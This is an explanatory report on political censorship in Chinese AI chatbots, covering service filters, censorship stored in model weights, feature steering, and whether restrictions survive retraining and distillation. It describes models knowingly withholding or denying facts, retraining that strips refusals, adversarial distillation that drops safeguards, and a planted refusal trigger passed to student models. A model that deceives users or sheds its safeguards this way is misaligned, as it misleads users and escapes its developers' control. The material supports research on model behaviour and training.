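A question counts as blocked in the table if the service blocked it in at least one of five attempts, so the table overstates how often someone who asks once will be blocked. DeepSeek blocked 37 percent of the questions at least once, but only 230 of the 1,200 attempts, or 19 percent. Baidu-Chat blocked 78 percent of the questions at least once and 42 percent of the attempts.

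Baidu-Chat blocked 13 times as many questions as Doubao, although both operate under the same law. But when Liu and colleagues tested a later version of Doubao, it refused more requests about China than any of the other three Chinese models. A company may block few questions because its model already avoids the subject or because the company doesn't mind the answers, so a low number of blocks doesn't mean that a chatbot is freer.

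The filters also applied outside China. In February 2025 the researchers tried the services from public networks in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan and found the same kinds of blocking. The main Chinese rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so the companies were filtering content for foreign users to whom those rules don't apply.

### Why output blocks come and go

If DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao rejected a question at the input stage once, it did so in all five runs. All four rejected "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" in both Chinese scripts, along with "What does 'May 35th' mean?" People use "May 35th" as a euphemism for 4 June, counting on from the end of May.

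Output blocks were much less predictable. Of the 349 questions that triggered one, only 29 did so in all five runs. On Kimi, questions that triggered an output block at least once did so in about 2.5 of the five runs on average.

An output filter checks the model's answer, which changes from run to run, so a filter that always applies the same rule could still block a question in one run and allow it in another. Questions whose answers hardly vary support this explanation. It is difficult to answer "Who is the leader of China?" without naming Xi Jinping, and DeepSeek's output filter blocked that question in at least four of five runs in every language. Answers about the sources of tension between China and the United States usually mention the South China Sea, and Baidu-Chat blocked that question just as consistently.

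An output block doesn't always mean that training failed. Qwen's filter removed an answer about China's leader that only called Xi president and attributed his influence to his position in the Communist Party. A Party newspaper could have printed the same answer, and no developer would train a model to withhold such basic facts. The filter had apparently reacted to Xi's name.

### Whether companies filter because training fails

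Ablove and colleagues argue that Chinese companies need filters because training isn't reliable enough to satisfy strict legal requirements. They acknowledge that their evidence about training is anecdotal, but it supports their argument. They found 57 short replies in which the model itself seemed to decline, including one to a question put to DeepSeek about the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's disastrous campaign to industrialise China. On average, a question that drew such a refusal did so in only three of five runs, which is too unreliable for a company that has to block the answer every time.

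But a simpler explanation is that filters are cheap and quick to update, and Chinese companies already know how to build them. Ablove and colleagues note in slides about their study that services such as WeChat have spent years developing censorship techniques. Rejecting a question before it reaches the model also saves the cost of generating an answer. A company might well filter questions even if its model never made a political mistake, and the national standard now requires it to screen them.

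The input filters fit this second explanation. DeepSeek, Qwen and Doubao each blocked exactly the same questions in simplified and traditional Chinese but a largely different set in English, as one would expect if the filters used separate lists of terms for Chinese and English. An input block also can't show that training has failed, because it stops the question before the model can answer.

Output filters are harder to explain by cost alone, because the company pays to generate an answer before discarding it, and the user sometimes watches it disappear. A company that trusted its model would have little reason to do this. Output filters are therefore better evidence for Ablove and colleagues' view, even after allowing for harmless answers that are removed because they happen to contain Xi's name.

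DeepSeek gave an unblocked answer in about 88 percent of attempts when it didn't search the web, but in only 22 percent when it did. Perhaps it searched mainly when the question was more sensitive. But search results also include foreign news reports, and a model that summarises them can produce a forbidden answer that it would never have produced from its weights alone. The filter would then be blocking material introduced by search as much as material that training had failed to suppress.

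Neither account readily explains Qwen's treatment of disputed territory. It rejected two of the three questions about sovereignty in English, yet usually answered both in Chinese. Alibaba may trust the model to give Beijing's position in Chinese but not in English, or it may have a cruder list for English. To tell the explanations apart, someone would have to run the same weights on the same questions without the filter and count how many of the blocked questions produce answers the government would object to. If hardly any did, the filter would mostly be a precaution against answers the model rarely gives.

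Qwen still used both methods in November 2025. Asianet Newsable's *Alibaba's AI Chatbot Seemingly Admits Its Cloud Poses Potential Risks* reports a test of Alibaba's new Qwen app by the technology publication The Register. When asked to describe the events in Tiananmen Square, the app returned a warning about "input text data", which is the wording of a filter. It answered a question about whether Taiwan is a country by stating fluently that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China.

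### Running the model without the service

In early 2024 Yu compared four Chinese chatbots on their own platforms with versions on Hugging Face and found that the Hugging Face versions were censored less. Running published weights on a private computer is a cleaner test because it avoids the company's filters and system prompt.

*R1dacted* did this with DeepSeek-R1. The model normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. On many questions about Chinese politics, it left its reasoning blank and gave a stock positive statement about China or, less often, an apology. The researchers counted both as censorship.

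The researchers took their subjects from 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet but survived in the archive of China Digital Times, a bilingual news site. They collected questions about these subjects from Reddit and Twitter and had GPT-4o write more. Before testing R1, they discarded any question that at least one of three other models flagged as unsafe. An older set of 1,156 questions about the Chinese Communist Party showed why this was necessary. OpenAI's o3-mini-high censored about 83 percent of that set too, because many of the requests were harmful in themselves.

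The final set contains about 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored. It gave the stock positive answer to 97.3 percent of them and openly refused 2.7 percent. Asked about the historical background of Taiwan's independence movement, it replied that Taiwan has been part of China's "sacred territory since ancient times" and gave no history of the movement. Refusals were most common for questions written by GPT-4o (7.8 percent) and least common for those from Twitter (1 percent).

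The researchers kept only the prompts that triggered censorship, so these percentages describe how R1 censors but can't show what share of political questions it answers properly. The results are still good evidence that official-line answers can come from the weights.

The empty reasoning also suggests how DeepSeek produced the behaviour. If R1 had only absorbed the official line from Chinese websites, it would probably reason its way to that answer, as it does on other subjects. It more likely skips the reasoning because it learned from examples in which someone had paired a sensitive question with a ready-made answer. *R1dacted* more cautiously attributes the behaviour to choices made during training, and the training examples are not public.

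The paper is probably wrong to describe R1 as the first model known to carry this kind of censorship in a locally run copy. In June 2024, Leonard Lin had already found political refusals in Alibaba's small Qwen2 model and described them in *An Analysis of Chinese LLM Censorship and Bias with Qwen 2 Instruct*. Willison (2024), summarizing Lin's test in *9th June 2024*, reports that the model refused over 80 percent less often in Chinese than in English, and that small changes in wording greatly changed its answers.

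The weights of a later DeepSeek model, R1-0528, also seem to produce different refusals in English and Chinese. China Media Project's *Tokens of AI Bias* (2026) reports that Can Rager and David Bau got the model to list subjects it has been trained to refuse, and got a completely different list when they asked in Chinese. A model can invent items, so each one needs checking against its actual answers. But if the lists are roughly right, an English-language test of DeepSeek is a poor guide to what a user writing in Chinese will find.

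### Hirundo's edited version of Qwen

In October 2026, CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reported a more recent test of Qwen by Hirundo, an Israeli cybersecurity start-up. Hirundo gave Qwen 500 prompts on 15 topics and says that 89.8 percent of the answers contained censorship, propaganda-like framing or political bias. After Hirundo edited the model's weights, the figure fell to 2.8 percent.

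If Hirundo ran both versions in the same way and changed nothing else, the drop shows that almost all of the behaviour comes from the weights. CBS News doesn't report which version of Qwen the company used or where it ran. Hirundo also chose the questions, decided what counted as bias, and planned to publish the edited model, so it had a reason to want a large difference.

The 89.8 percent figure depends heavily on those choices. Cybernews reports that Nous Research, an American AI lab, found propaganda in 22 percent of answers from Qwen3.8-27B before retraining it. Hirundo's much broader category also includes refusals and bias, and the two companies may have tested different versions with easier or harder questions. Neither figure measures how often Qwen censors political answers in general.

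CBS News also asked Qwen its own questions. The model denied that there are forced labour camps for Uyghurs in China and described vocational training centres in Xinjiang instead. The reply to a factual question about Winnie the Pooh, whom dissidents have compared to Xi, was a reminder to "use respectful language" and an offer to discuss China's development. A filter could have supplied this second reply as stock text. The first reply answers the question asked, so it more probably came from the model.

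### How a crosscoder compares two models

Running a model locally doesn't reveal how it censors an answer. To find that out, researchers have to look at the numbers it computes as it processes and generates text.

Each layer of a language model turns the text into a long list of numbers. Any single number means little, because the model spreads each idea over many numbers and uses each number for many ideas. Researchers therefore train a second, much simpler network to break the list down into recurring patterns called features, of which only a few are active at any moment. One feature might become active whenever the text is about baking, and another when it is about contracts. Researchers work out what a feature represents by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

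A crosscoder does this for two models at once. It takes the list each model produces from the same text and has to rebuild both lists from a single set of features. A feature that helps rebuild both lists represents something the two models handle similarly, while a feature that helps rebuild only one may mark a real difference between them.

Ordinary crosscoders tend to overlook such differences, because a feature that is useful for both models reduces the total error more than one that is useful for a single model. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, solved this by setting some features aside for each model:

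rebuilt list for model A = A's own features + shared features

rebuilt list for model B = B's own features + shared features

Training then minimizes the sum of the two squared errors. A's own features can't contribute to B's list, so nothing pushes them to become shared.

### The Party feature in Qwen

Jiralerspong and Bricken used this method to compare Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the crosscoder on 100 million matched fragments of text, half from web pages and half from conversations with chatbots. They named one of Qwen's own features "CCP alignment", after the Chinese Communist Party.

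The researchers then changed the strength of this feature while Qwen was writing, by adding its pattern to the model's activations or subtracting it, without changing the weights. The unmodified Qwen refused to answer when asked about Tiananmen Square. It produced something close to propaganda when they strengthened the feature, and gave a more truthful account when they weakened it.

Claude Opus 4.1 rated the answers to 30 test questions. Agreement with Party narratives again rose and fell with the strength of the feature, while the answers remained coherent. The researchers translated the pattern into Llama's numbers as well as they could, but adding it there had almost no effect.

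They also found narrower features for Taiwan's sovereignty, Hong Kong's status and criticism of Chinese lending to poor countries. Strengthening one of these made Qwen bring up Beijing's position in reply to an unrelated question. Kimi similarly tends to answer questions about Australia with answers about China, though nobody has checked whether it has a feature of this kind.

A second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, turned up another Party feature with similar effects. The DeepSeek model is built on Qwen and may have inherited the feature from it, so the two results aren't independent evidence about two companies.

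The broad feature is unlikely to be a fluke, because it appeared every time Jiralerspong and Bricken retrained the crosscoder. The narrower ones appeared in only some of those runs. The researchers were also looking for political features, since earlier work had led them to expect some. They report that most of the features set aside for one model don't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, and recommend the method as a first screening.

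Weakening the feature is a more informative test than strengthening it. Amplifying a pattern linked in Qwen to official Chinese prose will naturally produce official Chinese prose. Weakening the pattern gave the model no new information about 1989, so whatever was accurate in its second answer must already have been in the weights.

The experiment can't establish where the feature came from, and Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about this. Their results give reason not to assume that Alibaba put it there on purpose. Llama has an "American exceptionalism" feature, and strengthening it made the model assert American superiority, though no regulator required Meta to train for that. Text from the web may be enough to produce such features in both Llama and Qwen.

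*What political censorship looks like inside an LLM's weights (Qwen 3.5)*, an unreviewed blog post from 2026, goes into more detail about a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B. It describes three patterns in the middle layers. One marks a subject as sensitive in China, another determines whether the model refuses, and a third determines whether the answer deflects or gives propaganda. Later layers turn the result into words. These findings come from a single analysis of one small model, but if other researchers confirm them, a developer could presumably move a model from evasion to propaganda by changing the third pattern, without affecting which subjects it treats as sensitive.

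### Reasoning that the answer leaves out

Researchers can also compare DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning with its answers. If a fact appears in the reasoning but not in the answer, the model had it available.

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 subjects from China Digital Times's archive of censored articles and 20 subjects unrelated to Chinese politics, such as the 2023 Nobel Prize in Physics. They received neither reasoning nor an answer for 12 of the censored subjects. Four of those requests returned the error "Content Exists Risk" and eight returned nothing, which suggests a filter.

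For another 72 subjects, about 11 percent, the answer contained none of the keywords from the question, although the reasoning contained at least one. This never happened with the 20 unrelated subjects. It happened most often with subjects concerning the legal system, politics and history, and not at all with technology or the environment. Some groups are small. History had only 19 subjects, and about a quarter of them were censored in one way or the other, so its result is based on about five answers.

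The keyword test shows that R1 changed the subject, but it is weak evidence that R1 had any information about the original subject. Reasoning usually begins by restating the question, so a model with no information about an incident could still name it in the reasoning and then produce a vague answer about social harmony.

Qiu and colleagues estimated what R1 would have answered if it had followed its reasoning. They gave that reasoning to DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 is built on, and treated V3's reply as the expected answer. R1's actual answers lacked words such as "government", "transparency" and "facts" more often than V3's replies did. On broad topics, R1's answers also more often included "innovation" and "enhance", which are common in People's Daily.

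This comparison has two problems. V3 received a page of reasoning it had not written, with no question attached, and may have treated it as a draft to evaluate. That would explain why the words missing from R1's answers also include "objective", "dimension", "improve" and "suggestion", which have no obvious political meaning. The printed formula for measuring similarity is also faulty. With only two documents to compare, it gives zero weight to any word that appears in just one of them, so it ignores omitted words. The software may have used a better version, but unless that is confirmed, the similarity scores are hard to rely on.

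Qiu and colleagues also used DeepSeek's own programming interface, so something on the company's server could have changed the answers. They note that DeepSeek hasn't explained whether any filter operates between the reasoning and the answer.

R1 wrote reasoning for 634 of the 646 subjects that Qiu and colleagues tested, while every censored reply in *R1dacted* had none. Qiu and colleagues suggest that *R1dacted* found more censorship because it used smaller distilled models. But its main collection came from the full R1 and contained only censored replies, so it gives no censorship rate to compare. The results more likely differ because the methods did. *R1dacted* used English prompts and defined censorship by the absence of reasoning, so it couldn't have found a reply in which R1 reasoned about a subject and then avoided it. Qiu and colleagues asked in Chinese and looked for such replies.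 R1 apparently censors both with and without reasoning first.

### Do the models lack the facts or withhold them?

A model might fail to describe an event because its training keeps it from stating facts it learned. It might also never have learned those facts, perhaps because censors had removed them from its training text.

Proving that a model has a fact is easier than proving that it lacks one. One accurate, detailed account shows that the fact is in the weights, if the model couldn't use a search engine and the details are too specific to guess. Even many failures don't prove that the fact is missing, because a different question might elicit it.

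Research on honesty in AI provides some of the best evidence that censored models retain facts their answers omit. Most experiments on lying have to train or instruct a model to lie. Chinese open-weight models already give false answers about politics, so researchers in 2026 tested them on 90 questions with known answers. When asked to judge whether their own answers were false, the models did so accurately, almost as well as an uncensored model could. Some methods for encouraging honesty, including extra training, also got the models to state facts they normally omitted, and the most effective methods worked on DeepSeek-R1 as well.

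A model that had never learned about an event should have trouble recognising that its own account of it is false. But recognition is easier than recall, so a model might notice that its answer reads like propaganda without being able to name the victim or give the number of dead, just as a student can reject a wrong multiple-choice answer without knowing the right one.

The evidence differs a good deal from one subject to another:

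| Subject | What researchers observed | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| China's leader | Qwen's model named Xi and the filter removed the answer | A filter withheld it |
| Tiananmen, 1989 | Qwen3-8B refused, then gave a more truthful account when researchers weakened one feature | The model withheld it |
| Forced labour in Xinjiang | Qwen denied it and described training centres | Probably withheld |
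| Qin Gang's dismissal | Qwen reported the rumours in four of five runs, with web search on | Unclear |
| Taiwan's status | Qwen and DeepSeek stated Beijing's position | A required position more than a missing fact |
| Liu Xiaobo | A Chinese model described him as a Japanese scientist | Possibly missing |

Tiananmen is the clearest case of a model withholding what it has learned, because foreign text contains too many accounts of the event for a developer to exclude them all from the training data.

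It is less clear how much Qwen learned about Xinjiang. Its answer to CBS News used the Chinese government's term for the camps, which suggests that it had learned both the accusation and the government's reply. But it could have learned that foreigners accuse China of forced labour without learning much of the evidence. To find out, researchers would have to ask it for particulars, such as the findings of a named report, and check its answers.

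The case of Qin Gang shows why researchers should turn web search off. Qwen's four informative answers may have come from news articles it had just found, and its weights may contain nothing about the affair. The same problem affects every answer that Ablove and colleagues collected, because they left search on.

The question doesn't suit Taiwan well, because whether Taiwan is a country is a dispute over sovereignty. A model can know the island's entire electoral history and still recite that it belongs to China. The test for Taiwan is whether the model will also describe the elections, the separate government and the history of the independence movement. R1's answer about that movement omitted all three.

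A model is most likely to lack knowledge of events that few people outside China wrote about, such as a small-town protest described only in Chinese posts that censors deleted within hours. Many of the 646 topics in Qiu and colleagues' list concern particular incidents and disasters, and R1 changed the subject more often on incidents than on general themes. They interpret this as suppression, but R1 may also have known little about the more obscure incidents. Asking a non-Chinese model of similar size the same questions would help check this. If that model can't describe an incident either, there is probably too little text about it for any model to learn from.

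According to Cybernews, Nous Research describes Qwen's political training as a thin layer that a modest amount of retraining removes. That may be enough to undo the censorship if the model still contains the facts, but if it never learned them, the new training has to supply them.

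## Whether restrictions survive fine-tuning and distillation

Other companies often train a published model further for their own products, or use its answers to train a different model, mostly for reasons unrelated to politics. Whether a political restriction survives depends a good deal on the kind of restriction and on what the new training contains.

### Who can retrain a model

Someone who uses DeepSeek through its app can reword a question but can't retrain the model. Some companies let paying customers fine-tune a hosted model, which is how Betley and colleagues retrained GPT-4o, but the company still runs the fine-tuned model and can filter what goes in and out. People who have a model's open weights can retrain it and run it themselves without anyone's permission.

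DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights, and *R1dacted* describes retraining a model of that size as beyond the means of academic researchers. Small models are much cheaper to train. A forum post about some early experiments, *open distillation of hereditary traits*, puts the cost at about $3 for a teacher model's answers to 20,000 prompts and $30 to train a nine-billion-weight student on them. Distillation also works without the teacher's weights, since a developer can collect answers from a hosted service.

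None of this loosens the controls on public chatbots inside China. A Chinese company could retrain an open model to answer frankly about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, but it would still have to pass the usual security assessment before it could legally offer the model to the mainland public.

### Perplexity's R1 1776

In February 2025, a month after DeepSeek released R1, the American search company Perplexity published a retrained version named R1 1776, after the year of the American Declaration of Independence. According to *R1 1776*, the page that accompanies the weights, Perplexity aimed to remove the Chinese Communist Party's censorship and keep the model's reasoning ability.

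Experts working for the company identified about 300 topics that R1 might censor, and the company then retrained the model on 40,000 prompts about them in several languages. In an example from eWeek, R1 was asked how Taiwan's independence might affect the share price of the chip company Nvidia. It restated China's claim to the island and made no financial forecast. The retrained model, R1 1776, gave a financial analysis that included the risk of China retaliating with export bans, tariffs or cyberattacks.

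Perplexity tested the new model on more than 1,000 examples in several languages, using human annotators and language models to judge whether it evaded questions or gave sanitised answers. The company describes the model as fully uncensored and reports that it did as well as R1 on tests of mathematics and reasoning. But the company chose both the training topics and the test questions, so its test can't show much about subjects its experts overlooked.

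*R1dacted* independently tested R1 1776 on the roughly 10,030 English prompts that the original R1 had censored, and R1 1776 censored none of them. The paper did not take its subjects from the company's list, although the two lists presumably overlap a great deal.

This is strong evidence that the retraining removed R1's refusals and stock answers, but the test checked only for those. A long answer that subtly favoured Beijing would have passed, whereas Hirundo's test of its edited Qwen did count such framing. The R1 test also used only English prompts, which can miss much of a model's censorship. In *open distillation of hereditary traits*, MiniMax-M3, another Chinese model, was surprisingly honest about Chinese politics in English but far more censored when asked the same questions in Mandarin.

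The retrained model's answers weren't always accurate, either. For *R1dacted*, researchers got the original R1 to answer the censored questions too, then had two OpenAI models compare its answers with R1 1776's on 600 of them. GPT-4.1 judged the original R1 more accurate 58 percent of the time, and o3 62.5 percent. In one answer, R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for constitutional democracy. According to GPT-4.1, he was neither, though he did sign the manifesto.

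These percentages measure how often a judge picked each model's answer, not how often either model was wrong, and nobody checked the judges against human experts. Still, retraining could plausibly have this effect. A model trained to answer every question about dissidents doesn't learn more about each of them from that training, and it may learn to fill the gaps with things that dissidents typically do. GPT-4.1 also rated R1's answers as closer than R1 1776's to those of a third OpenAI model in about 70 percent of cases. That could reflect factual errors, a new slant in the other direction, or just a different style.

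### DeepSeek's own students

DeepSeek made its six distilled models by training Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples. If R1's censorship spread easily through its answers, the distilled models should have learned it.

The distilled students hardly inherited R1's restrictions. When *R1dacted* tested each student on the same 10,030 prompts, each censored between 15 and 30 answers (0.15 to 0.30 percent), most of them about the Tiananmen Square massacre. In 2026, researchers looking for models that give false answers about Chinese politics considered using the largest Llama student, but found that it produced falsehoods far less often than R1 did.

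The choice of prompts exaggerates the difference a little, because R1 had censored all of them and almost any other model would censor fewer. Even DeepSeek-V3 censored only 13.4 percent. But this selection alone can't explain a drop to 0.3 percent, especially since four of the six student models are Qwen models from another Chinese company.

The students probably didn't pick up R1's censorship because DeepSeek chose training examples to make them good at mathematics and programming, which gave them little chance to learn about Taiwan. *R1dacted* tested what happens when the examples do include censored answers. It added some of R1's official-line answers about Taiwan to 1,000 reasoning examples and trained a seven-billion-weight Qwen model on the mixture. With 30 added answers, the student censored its answers to 95.5 percent of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and with only ten it still censored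 82 percent.

A developer therefore needs very little material to pass censorship to a student model, about 1 percent of the examples in that case. The student's general ability barely declined. As the number of added answers rose from none to 30, its score on one set of mathematics problems fell from 84.6 to 81.2 percent, while its scores on harder mathematics and science questions rose slightly.

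The restriction also spread beyond Taiwan. As the researchers added more answers about Taiwan, the student censored more questions about other Chinese topics and more often skipped its reasoning on questions about biology, chemistry and physics. The answers weren't necessarily wrong, but a developer who wanted a narrow restriction would not want these side effects.

How much a student inherits also depends on which of the teacher's outputs it is trained on. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026) planted a trigger that made a teacher model refuse any request containing it, then trained students on data that included some triggered requests. Qwen students trained on the teacher's written answers refused triggered requests 62 percent of the time. The rate was 95 percent for students that also learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next token, and about 10 percent for students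 trained without the teacher.

Those probabilities are easy to get from open weights, but a hosted service may not supply them. A company that distils a downloaded copy of DeepSeek could therefore pass on more of DeepSeek's behaviour than one that collects answers through the website. The company would still need training material in which the behaviour appears. Llama student models showed a different pattern, so the exact percentages may not apply to other models.

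American companies worry that their own models' safeguards will be lost in the same way. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that a student can learn a model's advanced abilities without inheriting its safeguards, for example by learning from harmless programming answers that also teach skills useful for hacking. OpenAI has a commercial reason to discourage copying of its models, but the mechanism is the same as with DeepSeek's students. A student trained on examples without refusals has little from which to learn when to refuse.

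### A finance model taught by DeepSeek

In July 2026 CTGT, a San Francisco AI company, published a study of whether Chinese censorship passes to an American model. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) first reported the results. CTGT wanted to make OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B better at quantitative finance, and used DeepSeek V4 Flash as the teacher.

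DeepSeek taught GPT-OSS through short hints, according to Penligent's *AI Model Distillation Safety*, a software vendor's account of CTGT's research. When GPT-OSS made a mistake in a finance problem, DeepSeek supplied a hint at that point rather than a whole answer to copy. GPT-OSS continued from the hint, and CTGT trained it on roughly the next 100 text fragments. CTGT trained a second copy of GPT-OSS in the same way, with hints that GPT-OSS wrote for itself.

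To test for censorship, CTGT wrote 152 pairs of prompts. Each pair had one question about a subject sensitive in China and one about a similar subject elsewhere, such as the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine in the 1930s. Four language models, from xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, scored how fully each answer dealt with the facts. Their scores closely matched 96 human scores.

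CTGT converted these scores to a 0–100 measure of avoidance, then subtracted the score for each matching question from the score for the question on a Chinese subject. DeepSeek's gap was 45.45 points. GPT-OSS's gap was 0.43 before the finance training and −1.39 after it, so the student's answers were very slightly less evasive on Chinese subjects than on the matching ones. On detention camps for Uyghurs, DeepSeek's answer claimed that there was no evidence of them, while the student's answer described "internment-type facilities".

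In the Hacker News post *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, CTGT's founder, who posts as cgorlla, wrote that every student model scored within one point of the model it started from. By Penligent's figures, the difference for the student taught by DeepSeek was 1.8 points. That student's score moved away from DeepSeek's, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion that censorship didn't transfer.

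The headline of Albergotti's article goes too far, though, because this experiment didn't undo any censorship. GPT-OSS answered questions about China freely before CTGT began, and training it on a few hundred finance examples didn't change that.

A reader on Hacker News objected that the result was self-evident, since the training data contained nothing sensitive about China. cgorlla replied that the team had expected it but thought the debate needed data. That is fair, because banks and other regulated companies do worry about inheriting censorship from a Chinese teacher model, and they might realistically do narrow training of this kind.

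The study covers only one pair of models and doesn't establish why the censorship failed to transfer. CTGT also has a commercial interest in the result, because it builds custom models for cautious companies, which might buy more of them if they worried less about distillation. However, Albergotti reports that the models CTGT sells aren't based on Chinese ones. CTGT has published its prompts and scoring code, so others can repeat the test.

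The result is also weak evidence about products built directly on Chinese weights. The programming software company Cursor used Moonshot's Kimi 2.5 as the base for its Composer 2 model. Such a product starts with whatever restrictions Kimi has, and further training on code might leave them untouched. CTGT planned to test a Chinese student model next, but a product such as Cursor's would need a separate test.

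### When the official line does pass to a student

The experiments in *open distillation of hereditary traits* had a very different outcome. The teacher was Qwen3.5-9B, which denied or misstated documented facts about China roughly 44 percent of the time on a set of 90 questions. The student was Llama 3.2 3B, a small American model that had been pre-trained but not yet trained to act as an assistant. It learned from Qwen's answers to 20,000 ordinary prompts of the kind developers use for post-training.

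A language model then searched the training data for anything sensitive about China and flagged only four of the 20,000 items. After training without those four items, the Llama student still denied about 35 percent of the documented facts, up from about 1 percent before training.

| | CTGT | *open distillation of hereditary traits* |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen3.5-9B |
| Student | GPT-OSS-120B, a finished assistant | Llama 3.2 3B, pre-trained only |
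| Training material | A few hundred finance examples | About 20,000 general prompts |
| Teacher's contribution | Short hints | Complete answers |
| Official line in the student | No sign of it | Denied about 35% of facts |

Any of these differences could explain the contrasting results. The most plausible explanation is that GPT-OSS already had a settled way of answering political questions, and the finance hints did not change it. The small Llama model did not, and it learned from Qwen how to answer questions of every kind. If Qwen tends to dispute a user's premise or describe governments respectfully, Llama could pick that up from answers about other countries and later apply it to China. Early follow-up work mentioned in the post suggests that general political content may be responsible.

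Llama before fine-tuning is also a poor baseline, because a model that has only been pre-trained often doesn't answer questions properly and so has fewer chances to deny anything. A second test partly addresses this. Adding 660 prompts about China with Qwen's answers to the training data raised the student's rate of denial to 48 percent, while adding the same prompts with honest answers from Google's Gemma lowered it to around 5 percent. The same small student can therefore answer most of these questions without denying the facts, and a few hundred relevant examples had more influence than thousands of unrelated ones.

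A student model can also inherit traits from seemingly unrelated data, which researchers call subliminal learning. In the best-known experiments, a teacher model that preferred a certain animal wrote lists of numbers, and a student trained on those lists developed the same preference. Penligent notes that the effect was reliable only when the teacher and student came from the same or closely related base models, and that in one 2026 study it disappeared when the researchers trained all the student's weights instead of a small add-on. Qwen and Llama come from different companies, so subliminal learning is unlikely to explain the denials.

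*Imprinting* (2026) uses a cleaner design to test whether a student model can pick up a teacher's attitudes from unrelated training data. It trains students on answers to science and mathematics questions from three versions of a teacher: an ordinary one, one inclined to accept harmful requests, and one inclined to avoid them. All the students see the same questions and only correct answers, and their training data contains no harmful requests or refusals. The paper concludes that distillation can shift a student's behaviour. It studies attitudes to harm, so the result makes it more plausible that students can inherit political attitudes but doesn't show that they do.

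A filter for sensitive words therefore can't guarantee that a student model will be free of its teacher's censorship, although CTGT's result shows that the student doesn't always inherit it. To find out whether it did, a company has to test the finished model in every language it supports and compare the results with those from the same model before training.

### Refusals, framing and missing facts

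Refusals seem to be the least durable kind of restriction. Perplexity's retraining removed them from R1, and DeepSeek's distilled models barely inherited them. They are also the easiest kind to train in. When *R1dacted* replaced its ten added answers about Taiwan with a fixed apology, the student model censored 98.5 percent of the test questions, compared with 82 percent when the answers gave the official line. A refusal is the same short text whatever the question, so a model can learn it from a few examples and probably unlearn it almost as fast.

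Framing is harder to remove because it has no fixed wording, and some of it may come from the pre-training text. CEIAS describes a China Media Project investigation into the instructions Qwen3 generates for itself. For questions about China, these included rules such as "Keep the answer positive and constructive", while for the United States, Kenya or Belgium, the rule was to be neutral and objective. These instructions are weak evidence of how the model works. But if Qwen3 has learned something like a general preference for positive answers about China, retraining it to answer a list of forbidden questions could leave that preference in place for other questions about China.

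Developers who start from a Chinese model's base version, before its final training, can still inherit some of its restrictions. *open distillation of hereditary traits* reports that the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, which Alibaba publishes for developers who want to do their own post-training, showed a good deal of Chinese censorship. That version may have had some training beyond pre-training, so Alibaba could have added some of the censorship deliberately.

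The slant that GPT and Claude show in Chinese also survived their post-training. Yet framing isn't permanent, since 660 honest answers were enough to remove most of the Llama student's denials. Slant is harder to train out than an apologetic refusal because the retrainer has to find every subject where it appears and decide what a neutral answer would be.

Retraining can't bring out facts that the model doesn't have. If the retraining examples reward confident answers anyway, the model may make facts up, which could be what happened with Qin Yongmin.

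Distillation can sometimes fill such a gap by accident. A Llama student keeps what it learned in Meta's pre-training, even if its Chinese teacher omits it. But a developer who trained a new model from scratch mainly on a censored model's writing would pass on the omissions, because the student would have little else to learn from.

### Leaving the facts out from the start

A developer can also deliberately create gaps in a model's knowledge by removing a subject from the pre-training text. Anyone who wants to restore that knowledge then has to teach the model the subject, which should take far more material and computing power than undoing a refusal.

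In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea on knowledge related to biological weapons. They filtered documents on the subject out of the training text and trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtered models substantially resisted attempts to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning, for up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Existing post-training safeguards had struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps. The researchers saw no loss in the models' unrelated abilities.

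Filtering seems to give a political censor a restriction that outsiders can't easily remove, but it has a serious weakness. O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models could still use the dangerous information when it was in the prompt, for example because a search tool had supplied it. Likewise, a model that had never learned about June 1989 could summarise an encyclopedia article about it that a user pasted in, and wouldn't have been trained to decline. *R1dacted* found that even R1, which does have that training, showed no sign of censorship when asked to summarise and translate articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet.

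This weakness matters more for hiding a historical event than for hiding how to build a weapon. Building a biological weapon takes a lot of technical detail and the skill to apply it, so a few pages in a prompt don't make up for what the model lacks. But the facts the Chinese government most wants to hide about 1989 fit on one page, so a user can supply them in a prompt.

They would also be easier to put back into the weights. Slocum and colleagues implanted a single false claim using about a fifteenth of O'Brien and colleagues' 300 million fragments. A true account of one event should be at least as easy to teach, unless the developer had also removed everything connected with the event.

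A famous event is also harder to filter out of training data than technical knowledge about pathogens. That knowledge is concentrated in specialised papers and textbooks, which a classifier can recognise from their vocabulary. Mentions of the Tiananmen killings are scattered through many kinds of text and are often only a sentence long, so a filter strict enough to catch them all would discard much of what the model needs to learn about modern China.

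Filtering should work much better for obscure events, such as a small-town protest that survives only in a few copies of deleted posts. Removing those copies would not noticeably weaken a model. A company that later retrained the model to answer freely would probably not restore the event, because its experts could only put the protest on their list if they knew about it.
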